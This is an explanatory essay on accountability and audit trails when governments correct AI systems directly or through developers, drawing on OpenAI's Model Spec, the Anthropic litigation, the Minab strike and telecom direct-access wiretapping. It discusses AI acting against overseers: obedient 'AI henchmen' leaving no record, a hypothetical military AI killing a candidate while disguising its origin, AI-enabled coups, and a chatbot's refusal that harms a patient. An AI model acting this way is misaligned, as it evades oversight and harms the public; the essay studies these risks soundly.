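# Accountability and audit trails when states correct AI directly or through its developer

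## What are the two channels, and what does accountability require of them?

A state correction of an AI system is an act by a public authority that stops, restricts or changes what the system does. Examples include a regulator taking a chatbot offline and a court ordering a company to remove a feature. Governments have long corrected banks, drug makers and broadcasters, nearly always by addressing the firm. But many AI systems act on instructions in ordinary language, so an official could in principle write to the system itself.

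A state can correct an AI system through two channels. In the developer channel, the state addresses the company that built the system, and the company makes the change. In the direct channel, the state's instruction reaches the system without anyone at the company having to read it and act on it. The channel is still direct if company software carries the instruction or company engineers built the interface it comes through.

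There are serious arguments both for letting a state correct an AI directly and for having it go through the developer. Supporters of direct command want public decisions to take effect at once and see no reason for a private firm to stand between an elected government and a powerful machine. Supporters of going through the developer want a second party to read the order, so that it can ask for the legal basis, object, and keep a copy. Accountability depends largely on what evidence of the correction survives and whether that evidence can be traced to someone who has to answer for it.

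Suppose a health ministry learns that a popular chatbot has been giving some people wrong doses of a blood thinner. It orders the chatbot to stop giving dosage advice for that drug. Three weeks later, a patient who has missed two doses asks the chatbot late at night how much to take now. The chatbot declines to answer, although its old advice would have been right in this case. The patient guesses, takes too much and ends up in hospital with internal bleeding.

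### Three ways to instruct a system directly

A company could train its model to treat messages with a certain mark as coming from a government and outranking other people's requests. An official could then write to the model directly. The mark is the weak point, because anyone can type "this is the Ministry of Health". Every message to OpenAI's models has a role, such as "system" or "user", and the surrounding application, not the model, sets it. A "state" role would presumably need the same arrangement, with software that checks a credential and then attaches the label. Confidence that the ministry sent the order would depend on that software and on whoever holds the credential.

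An agency can also run its own copy of a model and instruct it as it likes. It might download a model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) are public, or have a company install a separate copy. This gives the agency a great deal of control over its own copy but very little influence over the models other people use. For example, a ministry could correct its own patient helpline this way, but commercial chatbots would not change.

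The remaining form is a control interface built into the company's service, which lets authorised officials block a topic in one country, for example, or pause the service. Officials choose among functions that engineers built beforehand, and software applies the choice. The designers decide whether the interface requires a name, a legal basis and an end date before it accepts an instruction.

### How a company carries out a correction

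Engineers still have to turn an order sent to the company into a technical change, and they have several ways to do it. They can retrain the model, which changes the behaviour at its source but is slow and hard to target precisely. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) concedes that training can teach unintended behaviour and that a model may generalise what it learns in unexpected ways. For example, a model retrained to avoid doses of one blood thinner might become evasive about others.

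Changing the system prompt is much quicker. The company places this standing text before a conversation and can rewrite it in minutes, and outsiders may never see it. Engineers can instead add a filter, a separate program that inspects questions or answers and blocks some of them without changing the model. The company can also withdraw access for one group of users, one country or everybody.

Even when no state is involved, such changes are uneven across products and plans. OpenAI's own notices, as copied in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), include an update of 29 October that made GPT-6 less flattering for people on the free and cheapest plans but left the main GPT-6 model on the more expensive plans unchanged. Earlier that month, OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT but kept it available to companies that build on it. A developer's statement that "we switched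 it off" can therefore be true of one product and false of another, so anyone reviewing a state correction has to find out which products it is true of.

### Where a government stands in OpenAI's ranking

The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, uses "developer" to mean a customer who builds applications on OpenAI's models. "Application developer" is a clearer name for these customers, because the developer in "developer channel" is the company that made the model.

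The October 2025 version of OpenAI (2025) gives every instruction one of six levels, and a higher level overrides a lower one. The right-hand column below shows how these rules apply to a ministry.

| Level | Where the instruction comes from | How a ministry's order could get there |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec and OpenAI's detailed policies | OpenAI writes it into its fixed rules |
| System | The Spec, OpenAI's policies or OpenAI's system messages | OpenAI puts it in a system message |
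| Developer | Application developers, and some defaults in the Spec | The ministry builds its own application |
| User | The person in the conversation, and some defaults in the Spec | An official types it into the chat |
| Guideline | Weak defaults in the Spec that context can override | OpenAI adds a default |
| No authority | Quoted text, files, web pages, output of other programs | The model finds it on the ministry's website |

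No level of authority is reserved for governments. A minister who types an order into ChatGPT has the same authority as any other user, and the order doesn't affect other people's conversations. An order that the model reads on an official website has no authority unless someone at a higher level has told the model to follow that site.

OpenAI has a system-level rule that the model should operate within applicable legal constraints, including local law where OpenAI deploys it locally. A statute therefore reaches the model through that rule and OpenAI's reading of the statute. OpenAI also forbids its models to pursue law enforcement as a goal of their own. The whole scheme assumes that states correct the model through the developer channel.

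Under that legal rule, when the law makes the model leave out something OpenAI would otherwise allow, each response has to tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. The patient should therefore have seen a notice that the law required the refusal, which is a small but useful piece of evidence. OpenAI also reserves the right for its models to keep providing "safety-critical information" where its basic commitments call for it. Advice on missed doses of a blood thinner arguably qualifies, so the rule, read literally, could let the chatbot keep answering the question the ministry wanted it not to answer.

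OpenAI issued a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, stresses judgement in unfamiliar situations together with faithfulness to human intent and oversight. As Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it, the division of labour still has three parties: OpenAI sets the boundaries, application developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", with the Spec still the only source of root-level instructions. A new tier for governments would hardly fit that description, so on this evidence a state still has no standing of its own.

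One section of the new version requires the model to actively support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to flag signs that someone has compromised its oversight. But the new version gives public authorities no rank, so the overseers are presumably the parties already in the chain. An unannounced instruction from a ministry could therefore look more like tampering than oversight.

None of this guarantees what a model will do. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A second gap probably matters more for tracing a state correction. OpenAI describes the Spec as an accountability tool that helps people tell a bug from a feature, but adds that it covers only the model and not the whole product, which also includes monitoring and policy enforcement. A filter ordered by a ministry could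 sit in those other layers, and someone who compared the chatbot's refusals with the published rules might then reasonably mistake the refusals for a bug.

### What accountability asks for

People often call an official or organisation "accountable" as general praise. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens distinguishes this sense, accountability as a virtue, from accountability as a mechanism, meaning an arrangement in which someone can call an actor to account. The second sense is the one that matters for comparing the channels.

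In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Courts, parliaments, audit offices and ombudsmen can all serve as forums. A newspaper can question and judge, but it mostly relies on others to impose consequences. If any part is missing, the relationship is not one of accountability. A ministry that publishes its order but takes no questions does not meet this definition, and neither does a company that answers every question from a committee with no power to act on the answers.

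A forum also needs facts to judge. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who says accountability includes "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility" as well as judging and sanctioning. In the blood-thinner case, the facts look quite different depending on the channel.

Suppose an official at the ministry uses a control interface to stop the chatbot from giving dosage advice about the drug. Within minutes the chatbot declines such questions, and nobody at the company has noticed. When the patient's family later asks the company what happened, staff can check the model log, which stores the system's inputs, outputs and actions. They find the refusal and perhaps a line showing that a government account changed a setting, but not which law the official relied on or whether the minister approved. If anyone wrote that down, the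 file is at the ministry. If the official had instead sent a message to a model trained to obey the state, the model log might contain the text of the order, but it would not contain the legal basis unless the official had typed it in. If the chatbot had been the ministry's own copy, the ministry would hold the model log too, and the family could ask only the ministry what happened.

Now suppose the ministry sends the company a letter that names the drug and cites a section of the medicines act. A company lawyer writes back to ask whether "dosage advice" includes what to do after a missed dose, and the ministry replies that it does. Engineers choose a filter because it is the quickest option. It blocks any reply in which the drug's name appears near a number, including the telephone number of the poisons helpline. The family can now find the letter in two places. The company's copy is an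 independent copy, meaning a record of an order held by someone other than the body that gave it. But responsibility for hiding the helpline is now in dispute, because the ministry never asked for that and the company would not have built the filter without the ministry's letter.

### Records, attribution, answerability and liability

Records, attribution, answerability and liability are easy to confuse. An order record is the evidence of a correction: who ordered what, under which power, why and when, what changed as a result, and who may see the record. Order records and model logs, combined in time order, form an audit trail from which an outsider can reconstruct events. Attribution means establishing which person or body caused a given change. Answerability is the duty to explain a decision to a body that can judge it and impose consequences, which is the actor's side of Bovens's accountability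 relationship. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or be punished for it.

A record can exist without attribution: a model log might contain ten thousand refusals and the minute they began, but no clue to whether the ministry, the company or a software fault caused them. Even if the minister admits on television to having given the order, nobody can demand an explanation if no court has jurisdiction and parliament has no right to the papers. And a minister who does explain, and resigns after a damning committee report, may still owe the patient nothing, because liability law determines whether the ministry, the company or no one pays.

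Attributing responsibility for the result of a government decision is hard, even in principle, because many people contribute to the decision in many ways. The American political theorist Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. He asked whether each person's act or omission contributed to the outcome, and whether that person acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected both putting all the blame on whoever is at the top, who may have had little to do with the outcome, and spreading it over the whole organisation, which leaves no one in particular to answer for it.

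The developer channel involves more people. The official, the company lawyer and the engineer who wrote the filter all contributed to what happened to the patient, and the engineer can plead that the order left no choice. The direct channel involves fewer people on the day, which counts in its favour, but whoever designed the panel also contributed, by offering "no dosage advice" as an option but not "no dosage advice, except after missed doses". In either channel, Thompson's questions about ignorance and compulsion can be answered only if somebody wrote down who knew what at the time.

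A record that a court, a legislature or a journalist could actually use therefore needs seven items:

1. The issuer, meaning the office and also the person who signed or clicked.
2. The legal power behind the order. Without it, a court cannot easily tell a lawful order from a mere request.
3. The exact content, in the words of the letter or the setting the official chose. A paraphrase is not enough when the case may turn on whether "dosage advice" includes missed doses.
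4. The reasons, including why the ministry thought silence safer than corrected advice. Bovens's forum has to have a justification to test.
5. The time and duration: when the ministry gave the order, when it took effect and when it lapses. These dates can drift apart. Releasebot first saw OpenAI's notice of 23 November 2026 about retiring GPT-5.6 models on 3 December. That may only mean the aggregator was slow, but a patient harmed in those ten days would want to know.
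6. The change actually made, whether retraining, prompt, filter or withdrawal, and on which products and for whom.
7. Who may inspect the record, and whether they have to know that it exists before they can ask for it.

The items do not naturally end up in one place. Information about who issued the correction, under what power and for what reasons starts out inside the ministry. Whoever runs the system is best placed to know what change was actually made, and in the developer channel that is the company. A control interface could record the change automatically, to the second, but omit the reasons if its designers never asked for them. Preventing each party from quietly editing its own part of the record is a further technical problem.

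## What record remains when officials instruct a model themselves?

A ministry that runs its patient helpline on its own copy of a model can change the helpline without writing to anyone. Suppose a deputy director at the health ministry signs in and adds "Do not give dosage advice for this drug" to the helpline's standing instructions. A minute later, the helpline starts declining dosage questions. The records of this change, spread across several computers, probably include the exact words and the time, but not the legal power used or the reasons, and quite possibly not the name of the person who typed the instruction.

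### From the keyboard to the refusal

The table shows the instruction's path through a typical set-up. Storage times vary widely because the ministry, its contractor and the cloud company each choose their own settings.

| Step | Typical record | Who holds it | For how long | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing in | Account name, time, network address | The ministry's IT department | Often months | The person, if several people share the account |
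| Typing the instruction | Exact words and time | The ministry, or the contractor that built the helpline | Whatever the software's settings allow | Legal power, reasons, end date |
| Sending it to the model | Traffic data, sometimes the full text | The cloud company | From nothing to some weeks | Legal power, reasons, the person |
| Processing it | Perhaps the model's written reasoning | Whoever runs the helpline | Often less time than the answers | The official's own reasons |
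| Declining a patient's question | Question, answer and time | The ministry or its contractor | Privacy rules may shorten it | Any link back to the instruction |

The account name may not identify who gave the order. If four people on the helpline team share a login, the record only narrows the order down to those four, and the one who typed it may have been passing on a phone call from the minister's office. Nothing in these logs specifies who may inspect them, and the patient's family would not be told that they exist.

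The model itself keeps no record of the instruction, which changes only the helpline's standing text, not the model's weights. If the family asks the helpline why it wouldn't answer, the model will generate a plausible explanation at that point, which isn't evidence of what the ministry decided. The deputy director also erases the old wording by saving new standing text over it, unless the software keeps earlier versions. Without those versions, an investigator would have the current instruction but couldn't establish what had changed.

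Most of these gaps would be easy to fill. The deputy director could have typed "On the minister's authority, under section 12 of the medicines act, until 1 March, because of three overdoses, do not give dosage advice for this drug." But the helpline behaves the same without these details, so officials have no practical reason to include them. A company lawyer who receives an order can delay it until the state provides the legal basis, but a text box accepts whatever the official types, including a false claim to have the minister's authority.

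How long a copy survives outside the ministry depends mostly on the contract. In 2025 OpenAI's standard terms for application developers let it keep inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to check for abuse. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research organisation Forethought, notes that government contracts often require zero data retention, which means the company keeps no prompts or answers. A health ministry has a decent reason to want this, since patients type their medical details into the helpline, but it also leaves the ministry with the only evidence about its own order.

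### Why the developer often can't see

A lawsuit in 2026 produced an unusually detailed account of what an AI company can see once a government runs its model. The Trump administration had declared Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop two limits on military use, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The administration justified the designation partly by saying that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war.

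The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this in August. According to its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's only role on military systems is to supply the model to the Department of War (the Defense Department's current name) or to a main contractor. Anthropic can't view the department's prompts, or access, alter or shut down the model afterwards. The department uses Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, which has a monitor that scores prompts for risk but can't intervene. Anthropic can't see the scores. In its brief in a parallel appeal, Anthropic (2026) added that it can influence how the model operates for the department only before deployment.

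The finding that Anthropic could not interfere is about as well supported as this kind of fact can be. Anthropic had an obvious interest in appearing unable to interfere, but the government, which had just as much interest in proving otherwise, offered no evidence of a technical route in and then backed away from the claim. The two limits at the centre of the dispute were therefore purely contractual. If an officer had told Claude Gov to do something the contract forbade, Anthropic would have had the contract but no record of the instruction.

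Some government use is less closed. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic learned of the problem and worked with the agency and its partners to fix it. What the developer can see depends on where the model runs and what the contract allows, so it can vary widely among government customers.

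Discussions of particular military uses went badly for Anthropic. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the company's limits. Anthropic denies ever asking for an approval role in operations. Such a call would have meant that a second party knew about the order. It would also have given a private firm a say in a military operation, which a defence ministry could reasonably object to.

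An Anthropic executive had apparently asked a software vendor about Claude's use in a particular operation, and Michael's memorandum justifying the designation also lists this among the signs of a "hostile posture". As the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted, nothing in the file establishes whether the executive was worried about the model's reliability, the law or something else, and Anthropic's chief executive had already confirmed that the company had no objection. Other developers could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to ask how their models are being used.

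### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the city of Minab and killed at least 120 children. US Central Command was using the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the software company Palantir that includes Claude. Although officials there were using a model rather than correcting one, the government held the logs of that use, as it would hold the logs of a direct correction on its own system.

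Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a June interview that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) quotes him as saying "we don't know exactly how these models were used". He also said he thought the military had kept to the principle that a human makes the final decision. The article points out that these statements are hard to reconcile. Amodei knew what the policy required but had no means of checking whether anyone had followed it.

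Accounts of the cause differ, and many of them rest on unnamed officials:

- Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blames people. Anyone who checked the target against old information would probably not have questioned it without also comparing recent satellite photos with earlier ones.
- Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause and that ordinary human error was likelier.
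- Just Security describes a preliminary military inquiry that traced the error to outdated target coding at the Defense Intelligence Agency. Investigators were still examining whether the fault began with an analyst, with an AI-assisted system or with both.
- The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* passes on a Los Angeles Times report about an analyst who had noticed changes at the site years earlier. Others missed the analyst's note, and the military's computer systems did not exchange information.
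- The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays three CNN sources, who said that officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The warnings were inside the targeting platform itself.
- EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target.

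Most of these claims could be true at once. A platform that draws on a stale database can recommend a school as a target, display a warning that the intelligence is old, and show both to a hurried officer. But the accounts differ on whether to blame the agency that kept the database, whoever left the systems unconnected, or the commanders who skipped the recheck. They also disagree about Claude's role. The Next Web reports that Maven uses Claude and other tools to generate and rank targets, while The New York Times reports that Claude picks out points of interest for intelligence officers and does not directly create targets.

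The platform's log for that target could probably settle much of this. It might contain the database entry that Maven used, whatever Claude contributed, the warnings on the screen and the account that approved the strike. If CNN's sources are right about the warnings, at least part of that record existed on the day of the strike.

Congress has tried to obtain the record. Air Force Times reports that more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon on 12 March to ask whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. The Pentagon gave its investigation to a general from outside Central Command. According to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, lawmakers say that the general submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has kept it since. Amnesty International USA reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to limit Defense Secretary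 Pete Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the findings. The findings were still unpublished in late October.

The legislature could ask questions and even punish, but it didn't have the facts. In many disputes it could have gotten a second copy of the records from the supplier, but here a subpoena to Anthropic would presumably have produced only a contract and a usage policy.

### What public-records law has reached

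Records of everyday, unclassified use are easier to obtain. In March 2025 the magazine New Scientist used the UK's Freedom of Information Act to obtain exchanges between ChatGPT and Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. Kyle had asked, among other things, why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. The same year, reporters in Washington State requested local officials' chatbot logs, and the cities of Everett and Bellingham handed over thousands of pages.

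A prompt can therefore be a public record, and an official's exact words can be disclosed. But the magazine knew what to ask for because Kyle had told an interviewer that he used ChatGPT. A patient whose question the helpline declines has no similar clue about what to request. Kyle was also asking for advice, and his prompts did not change how the chatbot answered anyone else.

The main statutes in both countries are broad enough to cover prompts. The UK act applies to information "recorded in any form", and the US Federal Records Act to recorded information about public business "regardless of form or characteristics". Officials must also decide how long to keep each kind of record. A general schedule from the US National Archives lets agencies destroy short-lived "transitory" records once they no longer need them, but it excludes records that provide evidence of decision-making. In a US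 agency, the deputy director's instruction would fall under that exclusion on any sensible reading, but a system that automatically deletes all prompts after a month would still delete it.

DiNapoli (2026) argues in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* that some of a president's prompts to an AI adviser, and some of its outputs, may fall under the Presidential Records Act. Congress could refuse to fund such a system unless it preserves prompts, outputs and logs, though claims of executive privilege might still keep outsiders from seeing them. Forethought's policy paper goes further and proposes that the law require comprehensive logging of government AI use and make those logs federal records.

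That would fix the retention problem but not the missing items. Freedom of information law gives people access to what an agency has recorded, but it doesn't require the deputy director to record a reason.

### The subordinates who would have remembered

When officials worked through other people, those people could often supply what was missing from the record. For example, someone who took a minister's call might have asked about the legal basis, complained to a colleague and, years later, told a committee about it. A group of legal scholars and AI researchers worry that obedient AI will remove that person from the process.

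Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make the broadest version of the case in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They observe that even dictators need soldiers and civil servants to cooperate, which spreads power through society. Replacing those people with AI systems loyal to one leader would end that dependence. They have in mind systems far more capable than those of 2025. They don't think such loyalty would arise by default, but they think leaders would have strong incentives to ask for it.

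*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) describes a form of presidential control that needs only existing technology. A US president can't supervise nearly three million employees, so civil servants can delay a directive, misread it or quietly resist. A model trained on the president's speeches and orders could check every memo against the president's likely wishes, leaving civil servants much less room to do this.

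The loss of witnesses is the problem most relevant to records. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) lists scandals that came to light because employees or officers spoke up, including the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the abuse at Abu Ghraib. Government AI systems won't speak up by default, because their builders will design them to protect secrets. Officials who realise this may deliberately give their most controversial work to AI.

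In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan describe "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their principal and have no built-in duty to obey the law. Henchmen at a tax agency could pick political opponents for audit without leaving any record of a conscious decision, so a taxpayer who sued would have no evidence to cite. Unlike human subordinates, an AI agent also doesn't have to fear prosecution.

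*Law-Following AI* (2025) describes a deliberately extreme scenario. In 2032, a president who is losing an election uses an AI adviser to secretly order a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. They hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge, imitating the coding style of foreign hackers to hide who did it. Because no soldier receives the order, none can refuse it or testify about it.

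A human operator at the helpline would remember who phoned, what reason they gave and whether anyone mentioned the law. The prompt log lacks most of this information. The operator's memory is also, in effect, an independent record that the minister can't delete.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose training government AI agents to refuse unlawful orders. A refusal might prevent the harm, but it adds to the public record only if someone outside the chain of command hears about it. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore ask whether a government system could report abuses to Congress by itself or comply with subpoenas automatically. They list these as research questions, and nobody seems to have answered them.

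### The case for logs and for direct command

Human witnesses are unreliable too. They forget, protect themselves and each other, and most never come forward. Forethought's policy paper raises the same concern about obedient AI, but also argues that AI systems are "in principle much more auditable than humans", because they write out their reasoning and automatically create records that other AI systems can search for suspicious behaviour. A human team that reviewed ten thousand tax files might leave a few emails about how it chose them, while an AI agent could leave ten thousand log entries, if someone has switched logging on and nobody has agreed to zero data retention.

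This reply is convincing about the agent's actions but much weaker about the order behind them. The model's written reasoning concerns the task in front of it, and will contain the official's motives only if the official typed them in. The tax example raises another problem, since an agent with a trained-in loyalty could act on it without any suspicious instruction. An auditor might still find the bias by comparing the ten thousand choices, which would be hard to do with a human team, but the comparison would not show who wanted the bias.

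The democratic argument is that voters can remove a government but not the executives of an AI company. Hegseth told Anthropic that his department had other vendors who would never hold "any veto power" over it, and Amodei publicly accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Rozenshtein points out that, by this reasoning, an AI that applies the president's preferences to millions of decisions looks like the height of democratic accountability, because the president is the only official whom the whole nation elects. He calls this conclusion logical but absurd, because he thinks expert dissent and bureaucratic friction help protect a country from tyranny. O'Keefe and colleagues are less worried and see significant benefits in helping a president carry out an agenda.

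The democratic argument is a good reason to let officials give orders directly, but it doesn't justify letting them hold the only record of those orders. Voters can't punish a minister for an instruction they never learn about, so the argument depends on some account of the order reaching people outside the ministry.

OpenAI has adopted roughly this position in its principles for national security partnerships. It says it is not the right institution to oversee how governments use AI, and it accepts that its own visibility may "appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings. It wants high-risk deployments to be open to government oversight officials with the authority, expertise and access to examine how agencies use the technology. Where the risk warrants it, audit logs, programs that detect misuse or AI oversight tools would supplement these officials' work. OpenAI also says it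 should not deploy powerful systems where no appropriate body can meaningfully oversee them, and it rules out uses that evade audit requirements.

This division of labour is sensible because an inspector with the right clearance could read classified logs that no company will see, and could question the official who typed the order. Whether it works depends on details the principles leave open, such as who decides that the risk warrants a log, how long the agency must keep it, and whether the inspector answers to the same minister who gave the order. OpenAI intends to build a kind of case law from its decisions on particular deployments, but it promises to share it only inside the company. It also doesn't specify what an audit log must contain, so an agency could comply by logging its prompts without recording the legal basis for any of them.

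## What happened when states had direct access to phone networks?

Phone networks offer the longest-running comparison between states that act on a system themselves and states that ask the company to act. In some countries, the police bring the phone company an order and its staff switch on the wiretap. In others, the security services have their own line into the network and switch on wiretaps themselves. A few operators work under both arrangements in different countries, so we can compare what the same company can tell the public under each. The company typically has nothing to report where the state has its own line. In Russia, the officials who were supposed to supervise the wiretaps also had no way to find the unlawful ones.

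### Russia's remote terminals

In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights describes a wiretapping system, known by its Russian initials as SORM, that every phone operator in Russia had to install to a specification the communications ministry issued in 1999. Russian law required a judge to approve a wiretap beforehand, or within 48 hours in urgent cases, but the equipment worked without any approval.

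An officer at a terminal outside the phone company entered a command to intercept someone's calls. The specification required the company's equipment to be able to start intercepting within thirty seconds and send the calls to the terminal, while hiding the data from the company's employees. The company supplied a password for the terminal, which the terminal then changed. The specification also banned the equipment from logging whose calls it was intercepting or what it had sent.

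Operators didn't see the paperwork either. Under a ministry order of 2000, nobody had to tell them about interceptions or give them the judge's decision. Russia's Supreme Court found that clause unlawful the same year and the ministry deleted it, but in 2006 the ministry told a campaign group that operators still had no right to be informed. When Moscow's city council discussed making agencies show a judge's authorisation before they got subscriber information, the security services replied that authorisations were classified. The law also gave the agency exclusive possession of the judge's decision and the papers behind it, so although there was a record of the order, at least for lawful wiretaps, there was no independent copy.

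Roman Zakharov, a magazine editor who led the St Petersburg branch of a press-freedom group, sued three mobile operators in 2003. He gave the Russian courts two judicial orders as evidence, both approving wiretaps of other people after the fact. One, from October 2002, covered interceptions from April to October 2001. The courts refused to admit the orders because they concerned other people. They dismissed his claim because he couldn't prove that anyone had tapped his phone, which only the security services could have known.

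Prosecutors were supposed to supervise the system, but they seem to have had trouble even finding out what the rules were. In 2007 an official from the Prosecutor General's Office telephoned the campaign group to ask for copies of the attachments to the SORM order, after failing to get them from the ministry.

### Why the court wanted the operator to see the order

The European Court of Human Rights let Zakharov challenge Russia's surveillance law without proof that anyone had listened to him, because the surveillance was secret, could affect any phone user and was nearly impossible to contest in Russia. The court found a violation of the right to private life. Its reasoning about the operator's role is in paragraphs 268 to 272 of the judgment.

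Paragraph 269 describes the duty to show the authorisation to the provider as "one of the important safeguards against abuse", because it ensures that the agency has obtained proper authorisation in every case. The operator only has to leave the wiretap off until someone produces the judge's decision, and doesn't have to assess whether the suspicion is well founded. An officer who wants to skip the judge therefore needs a forged document or an accomplice at the company.

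In paragraph 270 the court accepts that no system can rule out a dishonest, negligent or overzealous official. But it considers a system "particularly prone to abuse" if the services can intercept anyone's calls without showing an authorisation to the provider "or to anyone else". Paragraph 272 also takes into account a rule that banned the equipment from logging interceptions. A supervisor could inspect the agency's files on authorised wiretaps, but an unauthorised wiretap left neither a file nor a log. The court concludes that no supervision could detect unlawful interceptions under those conditions.

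The ruling's words "or to anyone else" suggest that a body other than the company could be the second party, and in paragraph 285 the court treats direct access as a reason for particularly good supervision. In *Centrum för Rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021), about the state's bulk interception of communications, the same court assessed the "end-to-end safeguards" as a whole, although it found shortcomings in the Swedish system. A state that kept complete logs and let an independent inspector read them would have a much better case than Russia had.

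Showing the order to the operator also does not improve the order. Zakharov submitted notes from Russian district courts indicating that agencies often sent judges no supporting material and that the judges never asked for any. Some authorisations covered every phone call in the area of a crime, and some had no end date. An operator would presumably have had to obey them, but it would have had copies to produce later.

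The court applied the same reasoning to internet messages in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024). Rules from 2018 required messaging services to install equipment that the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, could access remotely at any time. In paragraphs 72 to 75, the court repeated its point about showing the authorisation and found that the safeguards on access to stored messages were inadequate.

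The case also includes an example of the other channel, in which the state goes through the company. In July 2017 the FSB ordered Telegram, a messaging app, to help it decrypt some users' messages. The written order cited the statute and six court decisions from two days earlier, listed six phone numbers, and set a deadline. Telegram refused, arguing that it could not comply without weakening encryption for everyone. A court fined the company, another ordered that the app be blocked in Russia, and 35 people, including Anton Podchasov, challenged the FSB's order. They lost in Russia, but they had a written order to challenge, whereas Zakharov never had one for his own phone.

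### What operators can and cannot disclose

The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies, campaign groups, academics and investors, gave these arrangements a common name in *Defining Direct Access* (2021). The paper defines "direct access" as legal and technical arrangements that let authorities reach data streams without having to request access from the service provider, or even notify it. The technology can be quite basic. The term covers a law that lets officials enter an operator's building and use its computers, and a rule that traffic must pass through a government installation.

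Under direct access, a company receives no requests, so it can't count them, contest them or warn the customers concerned. If a gag order covers the arrangement, the company can't explain why its figures are missing. The Global Network Initiative prefers that governments avoid direct access. If they do use it, the Initiative wants public laws with proper authorisation, supervision and remedies; permission for companies to disclose interception on their networks; and timely notice to anyone against whom the state uses the data in legal proceedings.

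Vodafone, the British mobile operator, drew wide attention to direct access with its first disclosure report, which covered 29 countries. Cottrell (2014) reported in *Listening in*, for Deutsche Welle, that a few of those countries required unrestricted access to the network without a warrant. Vodafone's *Law Enforcement Disclosure Report 2015* (2015) explains that the company receives no interception demands in such countries because the agencies already have a permanent link. Vodafone asked governments to change laws that allow access without the operator's knowledge and control, and to tell companies which official had authorised each demand.

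Deutsche Telekom can count intercepted lines in some countries but not in others. In Germany, it counted 36,337 in 2025, not including data for the foreign intelligence service. For Romania in 2024, it lists intercepted lines as "Not available" because of "Direct access by state authority". The other Romanian entries, such as traffic records, read "Disclosure unlawful". The company asked for permission to publish statistics and was refused. If Romania allowed publication, the company could release its traffic-record figures, but it would still have no interception figures to publish.

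The Norwegian operator Telenor (2025) reports that in some countries it must give the authorities permanent direct access to its network, and that it has "no control or visibility" over what they intercept. The table gives its figures for 2025.

| Country | Interception requests | Blocking requests | Network shutdown requests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sweden | 3,814 | 6 | 0 |
| Denmark | 2,904 | 12 | 0 |
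| Finland | 2,446 | 5 | 0 |
| Norway | 1,544 | 4 | 0 |
| Pakistan | No figure | 2 | 85 |
| Bangladesh | No figure | 104 | 0 |

Telenor's missing figures for Pakistan and Bangladesh are consistent with direct access but don't prove it, because the company also leaves out numbers when the law forbids publication or when publishing could endanger staff. Even the complete figures are rough. Vodafone gives a hypothetical example in which one warrant against five people could be counted as more than 100 instances of access. It argues that governments should publish the totals, since no single operator sees them all.

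A state has decent reasons to hide its surveillance from a phone company's staff, since any of the company's many employees might know the suspect or sell the list of targets. But it can keep the surveillance secret from the company without keeping it secret from everyone or banning logs. Operators want to stay in control. The policy of the Nordic operator Telia Company (2023) is that governments should not have direct access and that the company should keep operational and technical control. The company may not be able to hold that position if a government threatens its licence. According to a 2014 report from the United Nations human rights office, governments had reportedly threatened to ban telecom companies that would not give them direct access.

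### The Athens wiretaps

From about August 2004 until March 2005, somebody listened in on the mobile phones of more than 100 people in Greece. The targets included Prime Minister Costas Karamanlis, his wife, several ministers, the mayor of Athens, senior military officers, activists, journalists and a US embassy employee. All were customers of Vodafone Greece, and the eavesdroppers used the wiretapping function that the equipment maker, Ericsson, had built for the police.

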